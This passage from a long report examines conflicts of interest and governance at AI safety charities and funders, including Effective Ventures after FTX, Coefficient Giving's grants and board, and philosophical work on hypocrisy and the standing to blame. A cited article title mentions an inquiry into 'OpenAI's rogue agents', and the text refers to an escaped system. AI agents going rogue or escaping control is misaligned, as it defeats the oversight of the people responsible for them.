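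The Commission was more critical of the years before the collapse. It was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. Nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognize conflicts, and the charity had not followed or regularly reviewed its own financial policies as its income grew. However, the Commission found no evidence that conflicts over FTX's grants went unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

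Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing". That description is generous, although the Commission did clear the trustees of acting against the charity. The finding on unmanaged conflicts would be more reassuring if the charity had always required written declarations, because the Commission could then have compared them with the board's decisions.

The British charity did better on the demand for outside audit than OpenAI did with WilmerHale, because a regulator with legal powers judged it against known duties and published the findings. The charity had reported the incident itself and cooperated fully, but it did not choose the statutory inquiry.

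### What Effective Ventures changed

The charities began their reforms soon after the collapse, and Robinson described how far they had got by about autumn 2024.

| Reform | What the charities did | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New trustees | Replaced every member of both boards and added reference checks | Boards of only four and three people |
| Donor checks | Began background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000 | The checks mostly find people already in legal trouble |
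| Conflicts of interest | Required written declarations, with a reminder each year and a question before each vote | The American charity's chief executive also ran one of its projects |
| Complaints | Named several contacts and set up anonymous forms that reach the boards | Regular reminders to staff stopped during the wind-down |
| Spin-offs | Made several projects independent, including GovAI and Longview | The others were due to take until about the end of 2025 |

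Allegations of sexual misconduct against a British trustee, who resigned, prompted some of the changes to the complaints rules. The charities also hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff. Robinson was open about holding two jobs, and promised to tell the board about any conflict of interest and step aside where appropriate.

The spin-offs may matter more than the other reforms. While the projects shared a legal entity, a lawsuit over one project's donor threatened all of them, and each got only a small part of the trustees' attention. 80,000 Hours became independent in 2025. Replacing the board or writing a good conflicts policy at Effective Ventures improves only Effective Ventures, which is closing down. The projects may copy, rewrite or neglect its policies. Each new British charity has its own entry in the public register, so a reader can at least check who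 its trustees are and whether any work for a major donor.

### Missing the fraud and mishandling the conflicts

Critics found it damning that a movement known for worrying about the end of civilization had not foreseen the failure of one of its biggest donors. The movement's defenders reply that professionals missed the fraud too, including Sequoia and SoftBank, which had far more at stake than any charity and far more experience of reading accounts. In May 2026 FTX's former law firm, Fenwick & West, agreed to pay $54 million to people who had lost money, and the accounting firm Prager Metis agreed to pay almost $11.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026). A charity with one in-house lawyer was not going to find a fraud that FTX's accountants had missed. Robinson doubted that even the new donor checks would have caught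 the fraud.

This is a good defence against the charge of failing to detect fraud. It is weaker against the charge of ignoring warnings, because the movement's leaders had heard from Bankman-Fried's former colleagues, whom an investor would have had to track down. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, a New Yorker article, argues that the leaders could not have known that FTX would collapse, but "had every incentive to ignore warnings". They could have acted on the warnings without suspecting a crime, for example by declining to vouch for him.

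The defence also doesn't excuse projects that spent promised money before receiving it. A crypto company can fail without fraud, and crypto prices had fallen sharply in 2022. A project that had simply considered what would happen if FTX stopped paying would have waited for the transfer before spending the money.

Effective Ventures could have managed the conflicts without foreseeing FTX's collapse, since everyone on its boards could find out who ran the FTX Foundation. A declaration form, a trustee with no ties to FTX to handle its grants, and a note in the minutes whenever Beckstead or MacAskill left the room would have cost almost nothing. Effective Ventures therefore rates no better than "partly met" on handling conflicts of interest before the collapse, because it had rules but did little to apply them. Better rules would not have exposed the fraud, and independent trustees would probably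 have accepted FTX's money too, but they would have been freer to ask how much of the budget should depend on it.

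## Conflicts of interest among grant-makers

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would also join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it made the grant mainly for the partnership with OpenAI, which it hoped would give it a role in the lab's approach to safety and governance.

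The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable labs, but it did not say whether those views included Amodei's and Christiano's.

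The disclosure let readers treat the funder's praise of OpenAI's leaders with caution, but it didn't change who made the decision or who got the board seat, and the page mentions no recusal. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that the two organizations were really exchanging "mutual validation", and calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

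Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and others launched Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had planned yearly informal reviews and a deeper one after three years to assess whether the partnership had changed anything at OpenAI, but it does not appear to have published any. Directors must keep board discussions confidential, and it is hard to prove what one director achieved, but Open Philanthropy could still have reported whether it thought the grant had worked.

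In 2024 Karnofsky moved to a think tank and wrote that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, given his marriage to Anthropic's president. Anthropic hired him in January 2025 without announcing it (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, resigned from Anthropic's board because the seat conflicted with that work.

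*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. Karnofsky is on neither of Coefficient's two main boards, according to its *Our Structure*, and Coefficient requires its staff to declare close friends and professional mentors among their possible conflicts. The article's claim that no mechanism ensures his job can't influence grants is therefore too strong. But the staff declarations are private, so outsiders can't check how Coefficient handles grants that affect Anthropic.

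### How much of the money comes from one source

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a small grant-maker, lists about $566 million in AI safety grants for 2025. Coefficient gave $409 million of that, or 72%. These figures are rough because they omit most government spending and count some money twice. They also include $85 million that Coefficient gave from a broader fund for catastrophic risks. Without that fund, Coefficient's share would be 67%.

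Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz now also supports some of the alternatives, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, used to fund alone. In SFF's main 2026 round, Tallinn was to provide $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. SFF uses its own recommenders, so an applicant whom Coefficient has rejected is assessed again by different people. But if Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety, both funds would shrink.

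Some nonprofits depend heavily on Coefficient. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, received a $25.6 million grant from it in 2025, more than a third of the $71 million that BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the Center for AI Safety got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, but the article is not always reliable. It puts Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011 at $336 million, and the true figure is about $7 billion.

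The same article reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Charities often record multi-year grants all at once, so one year of low revenue does not prove that a donor abandoned Redwood. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, about 12 times its 2024 spending. Redwood would find it very hard to replace a funder of that size.

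Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. A funder whose co-founder works at Anthropic therefore paid for part of an inquiry into Anthropic's main rival. Nothing suggests this affected the findings, and OpenAI chose the investigators.

A recipient can limit its dependence on a grant-maker. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that shares its origins with Coefficient, caps support from Coefficient and Moskovitz's foundation at 20% of its operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017). Few AI safety groups could adopt that rule today without shrinking drastically.

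### Criticizing the people who pay

A funder can discourage criticism without asking anyone to withhold it. Suppose a nonprofit gets 70% of its budget from one foundation, and one of the nonprofit's researchers drafts a paper arguing that the foundation's AI strategy is mistaken. The grant is due for renewal in three months, and the nonprofit's director suggests cutting the harshest paragraph because it is "not central". The foundation never sees the draft and might not have objected to it.

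A funder's choice of grantees can have a similar effect even if every grantee speaks freely. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, inviting founders to start AI safety organizations and listing initiatives it would like to support. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it also makes new organizations likely to share Coefficient's view of what the gaps are.

Most of the direct complaints come from people Coefficient did not fund. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accused it of rejecting her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The founder of Coordinal Research, whose $1 million request Coefficient declined, described a field with "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Any funder will anger some of the applicants it rejects, so these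 complaints are weak evidence of bias. But complaints would also come mostly from unfunded people if current grantees were afraid to speak.

Some recipients do criticize their funders. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, printed Elmore's accusation and examined Coefficient's ties to Anthropic, disclosing its own interest. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has publicly criticized Open Philanthropy for years. His organization lost its support after Moskovitz's foundation withdrew from several areas in 2024, but two years later Moskovitz agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons. Critics can evidently regain his support, though Habryka had a large readership and other donors, which most grantees lack.

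In October 2025, Coefficient conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

### Donors who invested in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz; Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-maker now called Macroscopic. At least five of the 13 grant-makers in Manifund's table therefore either invested in Anthropic or have a funder who did.

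Tallinn's giving often runs against this financial interest. His priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, most of which would probably make an AI lab less valuable. Off-switches and speed limits would be an unlikely way to enrich a shareholder, even if strict rules might hurt Anthropic's rivals more. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he had hoped to steer AI labs by investing in them, and that he thought he had failed.

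Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, the nonprofit that scores labs' safety frameworks, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, which could look like favouritism because Tallinn is an investor in Anthropic. But it has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The downgrades are good evidence that Tallinn's funding has not made SaferAI consistently lenient towards Anthropic, though SaferAI should still disclose the tie wherever it publishes a ranking.

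Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. In October 2026 Coefficient announced a broader rule for the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. By default, the shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, and neither Coefficient nor Moskovitz's foundation will keep them, so that Coefficient does not profit from the policies it pays others to promote. The rule is unusually strict and easy to understand, but it deals with financial gain, and Coefficient's social ties to Anthropic require other safeguards.

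### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 could soon make Coefficient's share of the field look modest. The seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A month earlier, it was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price, and the company's filing describes it as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, so the largest staff gifts are still to come.

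*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also matches some staff donations at up to three to one. At the highest rate, a $1 million gift from an engineer would bring a charity $4 million, $3 million of it from the company. A nonprofit that refuses money from labs but accepts it from their employees would have to decide whether to accept the match.

Karnofsky himself described this difficulty on LessWrong, writing that many of Anthropic's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. A nonprofit that hopes for these donations has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic even before it receives any.

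Some organizations limit whose money they accept. METR takes no money from AI companies' executives or from people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and it told Transformer, a publication of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, that it is generally stricter than this in practice. The Tarbell Center and the Astralis Foundation, a grant-maker, take no money from major AI companies or their staff. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policy on such gifts at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

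Even a strict policy may not keep out money that arrives through an intermediary. Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, both seek outside contributions and have supported Tarbell. If an Anthropic employee gave to one of their AI funds and the fund paid Tarbell, the employee's money could reach an organization that would have refused a direct donation. The intermediaries could prevent this by keeping donations from lab staff in a separate account and telling recipients which account a grant came from.

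TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises another concern, that a sharp fall in AI shares would also reduce the money for examining the labs, perhaps just as the labs were cutting their own safety budgets. Charities can limit that risk by selling donated shares at once, but they can do less about a donor who keeps shares and gives a little each year. Asked about his organization's reputation, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." That is accurate today, since Coefficient's money still comes mostly from Facebook, but Smith also calls the organization a favourite of Anthropic executives.

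The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict. Manifund expects it to give $250 million for AI safety in 2026, second only to Coefficient. The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out that most of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. An evaluator that took its money would be funded by the body that controls OpenAI.

### What grant-makers publish

Most of the larger funders publish at least some of their grants, but Manifund found many gaps.

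| Grant-maker | What it publishes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A searchable database of grants | Omits at least two very large grants, one of $160 million and one of more than $70 million |
| SFF | Each round's recommendations and each funder's total | Two of the 12 recommenders in 2026 were anonymous |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed in August 2026) | A database of grants since 2017 | Roughly 123 grants worth $4.9 million are missing |
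| Longview Philanthropy | Its yearly total | Few figures for individual funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | Some grants | No list, by 1 November, of the AI safety grants it was finalizing in June |
| Manifund | Proposals, grants and donations | Few, since everything on the platform is public |

Funders reveal little about why they reject applications. In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, published the emails in which Open Philanthropy and Longview had turned it down. Open Philanthropy doubted the group's "political aptitudes" but gave no scores or benchmarks. Longview wrote only that it had found better opportunities. The director argued that funders should score applications against written criteria, as many public agencies do, so that applicants can see what counts and staff can't simply favour people they like.

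A grant-maker objected that applicants would chase the score, for example by holding hundreds of low-quality meetings with less relevant congressional staff. That could happen, but a funder could also score the quality of the meetings and overrule the total when it is misleading. Publishing the criteria and overall results would be a modest start. One small programme, grantmaking.ai, reported receiving 581 applications, screening out 143 and funding 33.

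SFF has been the most open about a recent mistake. Its chief executive admitted that the 2026 process "created confusion and uncertainty" and that some applications its evaluators recommended did not go forward. SFF also corrected its earlier claim that a panel of outside organizations could veto grants. It has named four of the panel's nine members, including the Center for AI Safety. Groups that give opinions on one another's funding have an obvious conflict of interest, so SFF should name the other five.

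Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, now discloses less about personal ties than it did in 2017. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, five months after announcing the OpenAI grant it generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones. It explained that some had intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. That reason is fair, since a junior employee may not want a relationship made public. But the privacy argument is weaker for the $30 million OpenAI grant, which involved the executive director's future brother-in-law, and Open Philanthropy did leave that disclosure online.

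Coefficient Giving's internal rules are fairly thorough. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which can be disclosure to the people who approve the grant, review by an independent person or full recusal. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, as Karnofsky did at OpenAI.

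Two older foundations have stricter rules. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) bars conflicted people from the decision. The MacArthur Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest* requires a yearly report to its audit committee on every conflicted transaction and what the foundation did about it. Coefficient argues that it would miss some of its best opportunities if it ruled out every grant involving a personal connection. Recusal would still allow those grants, because only the conflicted person has to step aside. The difficulty in a small field is finding someone else who knows the subject well enough to make the decision.

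Coefficient is currently rated "partly met" on handling conflicts of interest because its policy is public but readers can't see how often staff recuse themselves. It could publish only totals to protect staff privacy. For example, it might report that 60 of the 232 AI grants Manifund counted for 2025 involved a declared tie, that an independent reviewer examined 20 and that staff recused themselves from 15.

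### The Future of Life Institute's Swedish grant

Grant-makers also have to check who is asking for money. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, sent a letter of intent for a $100,000 grant to a foundation connected to *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish far-right news site. Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates extremism, revealed the offer in January 2023. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, had signed the letter, and his brother, a journalist, had contributed to the site.

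The Institute replied that it had never paid any money. It said it had responded favourably to the proposal at first, then learned more about the applicant and rejected the grant in late 2022, before Expo published its article. It condemned the site's views and denied that Tegmark's brother had been involved or stood to benefit.

If that account is right, the check worked but came much too late. The Institute had made an offer before learning what a Swedish speaker could have found by reading the site, and Tegmark grew up in Sweden. The family connection was another reason to have someone else assess the application from the start. The case is weak evidence about the Institute's politics, since it withdrew the offer and the sum was small compared with its other grants.

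The public learned of the Institute's decision from journalists. SFF was more open in October 2026, when it announced that it was dropping its recommendation to fund the researcher John Wentworth because of his public statements. It had published the recommendation only three days earlier, so it too had checked late.

### Karnofsky on nonprofit boards

A grant-maker's board should catch such mistakes, but Karnofsky doubted that nonprofit boards are good at this. In his 2022 essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, he argued that they combine great power with little engagement, unclear responsibilities and almost no accountability. Unlike a company's directors, whom shareholders can replace, a nonprofit's directors usually answer to nobody. They spend a few hours on the job every few months and get most of their information from the chief executive they are supposed to supervise. He thought their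 most important task was to decide whether that person should stay, and that they should be clear about who was responsible for what.

Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board and helped run the field's largest funder, so he had direct experience of these problems. The essay appeared months before FTX collapsed and more than a year before OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss Altman. Its account fits Effective Ventures' trustees well, but OpenAI's directors in 2023 understood they could dismiss the chief executive and failed for other reasons.

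Coefficient's own board differs from the ones he described. The company that employs its grant staff has four managers: Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell. Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of the money, which gives them a strong reason to pay attention. But Berger is the chief executive, and Hassenfeld leads an organization that Coefficient supports. Coefficient is therefore rated "not met" on the test for an independent board. Its defenders can fairly reply that Tuna and Moskovitz are giving away their own fortune and may supervise it as they like. That defense will weaken as Coefficient takes in more money from other donors, including people who work at the labs its grantees examine.

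## Whether inconsistency weakens the case for safety rules

Labs, safety nonprofits and grant-makers have all fallen short of rules that they or their allies recommend. A lab that dislikes those rules can point to this record instead of arguing about the rules themselves. Philosophers have studied how much such a reply weakens the case for the rules, and a hypothetical example helps to test their answers.

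A nonprofit with ten employees publishes a report urging every AI lab to put its whistleblowing policy online. It argues that staff often see dangers before anyone else, and that outsiders can't judge a policy they can't read. It also says that 18 of the 25 lab employees it interviewed in confidence were afraid to report a safety problem. The nonprofit has no whistleblowing policy of its own. A lab finds this out and tells reporters that the nonprofit should start with itself.

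### "You do it too"

Logicians call the lab's reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and textbooks list it as a fallacy. In *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, Aikin (2008) gives the example of a father who smokes and tells his son not to. The son can point out that his father smokes, but that doesn't make smoking any less harmful. Likewise, the nonprofit's lack of a policy doesn't affect whether lab staff see dangers early. In *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, Lumer (2011) sums up the traditional view of such replies as a legitimate request for coherence but not a good argument. The lab may fairly ask the nonprofit to write a policy, but the nonprofit's failure to have one doesn't justify keeping the lab's policy private.

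Aikin thinks the textbook account is incomplete because hypocrisy can be indirect evidence. Such evidence matters most when the audience has to take the speaker's word, as with the 25 interviews. A group that is careless about whistleblowing in its own office may also have been careless in choosing whom to interview. Aikin extends this suspicion to arguments that look sound, since an insincere or incompetent speaker may have picked the evidence in ways a newcomer won't notice. The nonprofit could address most of these doubts by publishing its questions and explaining how it found the interviewees, but adopting a whistleblowing policy would do little to confirm the number 18.

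Inconsistency can also be a sign that speakers doubt what they are saying. Aikin limits this inference to people who habitually break their own rule, in similar circumstances and at about the time they recommend it. A vegetarian who gives in and eats ribs once is weak-willed rather than insincere. If the nonprofit meant to write a policy last spring and never did, it probably still believes in such policies. Its sincerity would be much more doubtful if an employee had asked for a policy and the director had refused because it would encourage complaints.

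A critic might also infer that the rule is impractical. People who recommend a rule should want to follow it, so if they have the means and still don't, the rule may be too demanding. Aikin's version of this argument allows for a lack of resources and for different circumstances, but not for neglect or self-interest, which are common reasons for breaking a rule. Direct evidence of whether organizations can follow the rule is better. OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit MATS have all published their whistleblowing policies, so the rule is clearly practical.

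Sometimes the critic's own failure supports the criticism, a reversal Aikin calls "tu quoque judo". He imagines passengers on a train with an armed robber. Together they could overpower him, but anyone who rushes him alone will be shot. A passenger who urges everyone to attack is not a hypocrite for staying seated until the others agree. Anthropic takes a similar position on pausing AI development. It will consider a pause if its competitors pause too, but it won't pause alone. If Anthropic is right about the competition, its refusal is evidence that the industry needs a rule that binds everyone. But a lab could give the same excuse for skipping any safeguard that costs money, so it should have to show that acting alone would be useless or ruinous. The nonprofit can't use this defence, because it could publish a policy tomorrow whatever anyone else did.

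Scientific American has warned that accusing someone of hypocrisy tends to cut short any examination of what that person said. This is a real problem here, because a lab that replies only about the nonprofit's office has given no reason for keeping its own policy private.

### Who may condemn a lab

Suppose the nonprofit's director now tells a journalist that the lab is betraying its staff. This is blame as well as advice, and the lab may ask what entitles the director to blame anyone. Philosophers call this entitlement the standing to blame.

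*Tirar la primera piedra* (Cohen 2007), the Spanish translation of a 2006 paper, starts from a radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain condemned Palestinian terrorism. G. A. Cohen questions the ambassador's right to condemn it with such indignation, though he does not dispute the ambassador's claim that nothing justifies deliberately targeting innocent civilians. He argues that a person under criticism can challenge the critic's standing without denying the charge. "Look who's talking" means that the critic has done something similar or worse, which is what the lab would tell the nonprofit. "You're involved in it yourself" means that the critic shares responsibility for the act being criticized. OpenAI could say this to Coefficient Giving, which once funded it and held a seat on its board, if Coefficient condemned how OpenAI governed itself in those years.

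R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that a critic's own conduct should matter because blaming people commits the blamer to self-scrutiny, according to the passages quoted in Todd (2019), *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*. In Wallace's view, everyone has an interest in avoiding condemnation, and hypocrites treat other people as less important by overriding that interest in others while protecting it in themselves. Todd objects that a person can blame hypocritically in private, or even blame a character in a television series, without anyone suffering social disapproval.

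Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, avoid this problem by looking at what a person is disposed to do. On their account, hypocrites have broken a rule and are disposed to blame others, but not themselves, for breaking it, without a good reason for the difference. They thereby reject that moral rules apply to everyone alike, and so reject the equality of persons. But people have a right to blame one another only because they are equals. By rejecting that equality, hypocrites forfeit the right, much as a son who disowns his parents can't later demand an inheritance. This last step is the least secure, because the son ended the relationship on which his claim rested, whereas people remain equals even when one of them behaves unfairly.

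Todd offers a simpler account, in which critics have standing if they are genuinely committed to the value at stake. He compares three shopkeepers who are furious at a shoplifter. One steals from other shops, one has tried to but his car kept breaking down, and one would steal if he had a car. Todd thinks all three lack standing, since they differ only in luck. On this view, a charity that would fire a whistleblower but has never had one is in no better position to blame a lab than a charity that has fired one. Fritz and Miller would call only the second charity hypocritical. Todd's view seems fairer, but it is harder to apply, because outsiders rarely know what a director would do.

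According to Fritz and Miller, critics can regain their standing by becoming as ready to blame themselves as they are to blame others. Anthropic went some way towards this in 2024, when a co-founder conceded that its non-disparagement terms conflicted with its mission. Todd adds that critics recover a reputation for good judgment more slowly, as a film critic would after praising a notorious failure.

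The main objection to all these accounts is that a critic without standing may still be right. Cohen himself insisted on this. He thought it could be better for two wicked superpowers to condemn each other than for both to keep quiet, because the public would learn about both. Given xAI's own record, Elon Musk was poorly placed to accuse OpenAI of abandoning its mission, but his lawsuit still produced sworn testimony that the public would not otherwise have had.

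The philosopher Macalester Bell denies that hypocrisy removes a person's standing to blame others, partly because people can learn from the morally corrupt. Fritz and Miller answer that this confuses the value of blame with the right to blame. They accept that blame without standing can be appropriate overall if silence would be bad enough. This makes the dispute much less important for AI policy, where the public mainly needs to know whether a charge is accurate.

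Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, agrees that hypocritical blame can be better than silence, but still thinks it wrong because the critic had a better option, which was to put their own similar fault up for discussion along with the other person's. The critic may know from experience how the fault arises, and the other person is less likely to become defensive. The nonprofit could do this in one paragraph of its report by admitting that it has no policy and giving a date for adopting one. Upadhyaya concedes that two wrongdoers may also talk each other into excuses. For example, an evaluator that wants to keep its access to a lab could easily agree with the lab that neither needs to publish anything.

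These theories describe people who feel resentment and guilt, so they apply only loosely to organizations. They are also about blame, and someone can propose a law without blaming anyone. A legislator deciding whether to make labs publish their policies needs to know whether the requirement would work, but doesn't need to know whether the nonprofit is entitled to be indignant.

Arguing about standing can still be useful. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* argues that such disputes matter because they can help people understand the wrong itself. If the nonprofit replies that it is too small to need a policy, both the nonprofit and the lab have to explain what the duty to have one depends on.

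### What a ten-person charity owes

A small charity can argue that labs should have heavier duties because labs could do far more harm, which is the reasoning behind SB 53's revenue threshold. Aikin gives the similar example of a father who sends his child to bed at 7:30 but stays up later himself. He is not applying a double standard, because adults need less sleep.

The argument works well for duties that arise from building dangerous models. A charity without a model has no release to test and no escaped system to report. But a whistleblowing policy also protects the person who complains, and the Nonlinear dispute suggests that employees of a tiny charity may need that protection at least as much as engineers at a lab do. The policy's contents should depend on the charity's size. An anonymous hotline makes little sense in an office where everyone would recognize the complaint, but a single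 page naming a trusted outsider who will hear complaints would be enough. The expense of a yearly outside audit is a good reason to exempt a small charity from one, but putting a page on its website costs too little to justify an exemption.

Fritz and Miller's account also makes it harder for the nonprofit to excuse itself because it is small. They imagine a man who cheated on a spelling quiz and condemns a woman for cheating on the entrance test for American law schools. He can still be a hypocrite, even though his fault is much smaller. A critic is justified in holding others but not himself to a rule only if he has a good reason and is actually acting on it. The nonprofit therefore couldn't justify its exemption by its size if it thought of that reason only after the lab had complained. If it believes that small groups deserve an exemption, it should include a size threshold in its original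 demand, as the drafters of SB 53 did.

Critics of this argument point out that small organizations can have a lot of power. METR is much smaller than the labs it reviews, but if it mistakenly judged a dangerous model safe, that could help keep the model in use. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, asked Congress to support independent audits, for example by requiring them for some AI systems and licensing the auditors. She described auditors as a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency, because labs could show them confidential information. The public would then have to trust the auditors about information it could not see, so these auditors should follow conflict-of-interest rules at least as strict as a lab's.

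Coefficient Giving is a grant-maker and builds no models, but its funding decisions can keep a nonprofit open or close it. A bad grant does harm more slowly and less directly than a bad model, so a funder doesn't need an emergency reporting system. But it has much less excuse for weak disclosure or a board that isn't independent. The invented nonprofit could also lose its excuse, even without hiring anyone, if it started auditing labs.

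### From failed boards to outside rules

Some advocates, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argue that failures of self-governance show the need for regulation. In September 2024 Toner told a Senate subcommittee that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

Toner testified that labs are under financial pressure because they need billions of dollars for chips and compete fiercely for investors and staff. She also said the science of testing AI is too immature to establish how much testing is enough. Under this pressure and without a clear standard, some companies fit their safety work to the launch date, which she compared to planning rocket launches the same way. She concluded that policymakers had to step in. Lawfare similarly wrote that the 2023 board crisis had highlighted the shortcomings of self-regulation.

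The evidence for this pressure now goes well beyond one board, and includes the labs' weakened pledges to pause and OpenAI's reported haste in testing its newest models. Other boards might not lose as OpenAI's did, since its directors had prepared badly. A board's failure also doesn't prove that a government would do better, and California's legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. But even a weak law, unlike a voluntary promise, binds competitors at the same time, so a careful lab doesn't have to take the risk of acting alone.

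The failures of safety nonprofits fit Toner's explanation less well. Effective Ventures' trustees had no shares to protect, yet they rarely discussed their own conflicts of interest. Friendship, inattention and part-time boards can evidently weaken oversight even without a profit motive. This strengthens the general claim that good intentions are not enough, but the claim then also applies to the charities that make it. An advocate who supports outside rules for labs for this reason should also accept them for evaluators and large grant-makers. In the Effective Ventures case, the public learned more from the British regulator's inquiry than from the investigation the charities had commissioned.

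A sceptic may reply that people who can't govern their own organization are poorly qualified to design rules for others. Aikin gives this some support. He thinks repeated failure in an area counts against a person's authority there, and he would not take marriage advice from a man who beats his wife. But the areas have to overlap, and Aikin doubts that the gambling of William Bennett, an American campaigner for moral virtue, discredited his views on honesty. Running an office takes only some of the skills needed to draft a law, but inexperience at running one can still lead to badly designed rules. A nonprofit that has never handled a complaint might demand anonymous hotlines for every AI developer, without realizing that they are nearly useless in very small companies.

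People can also learn from their own failures. *Tu Quoque?* (2002), a conference paper on accusations of inconsistency, points out that a parent who took drugs as a teenager may be especially qualified to warn a child about them. This is true only if the person learned the right lesson, which Toner's proposals let us roughly check. OpenAI's directors had depended on Altman for information that they came to distrust. Toner asked for mandatory disclosure, outside audits and better legal protection for whistleblowers, all of which could have given the directors other sources. None of her proposals covers how a board should dismiss a chief executive, although she and her fellow directors handled Altman's dismissal badly. The omission makes sense if she thinks that public safety should not depend on a board's ability to remove a chief executive.

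The nonprofit without a whistleblowing policy is weak evidence for Toner's argument, because it had no financial incentive to go without one. But it illustrates how an organization can believe in a rule and still neglect it when nobody checks. If the nonprofit offers legislators a model whistleblowing law, the legislators should show the draft to people who have run reporting systems, including some at the labs. They could also ask the nonprofit to adopt the policy itself and report after six months on what went wrong.

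## Experiments and polls on hypocrisy and trust

A sound argument can still fail to persuade if the audience distrusts the person making it. Psychologists have measured how much trust people and organizations lose when they break their own rules, mostly in studies of climate scientists, charities and invented characters who cheat in exams. The results apply to AI safety only by analogy.

### Climate scientists with large carbon footprints

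In the closest parallel, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. The researcher advises the audience to fly less and save energy at home, then recommends one public policy, such as a carbon tax. Someone asks how much energy the researcher uses at home. Participants were randomly assigned to read either that he has a modest home and a low bill, or that he has a large home, a high bill and no efficient appliances.

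Participants then answered six questions about the researcher's credibility, which Attari and colleagues combined into a scale from −1 to +1. The frugal researcher scored +0.51 and the wasteful one +0.07. In the team's first experiments, published in 2016, the same comparison gave +0.55 and 0.00, and wastefulness reduced the researcher's credibility among both people who cared about climate change and those who didn't.

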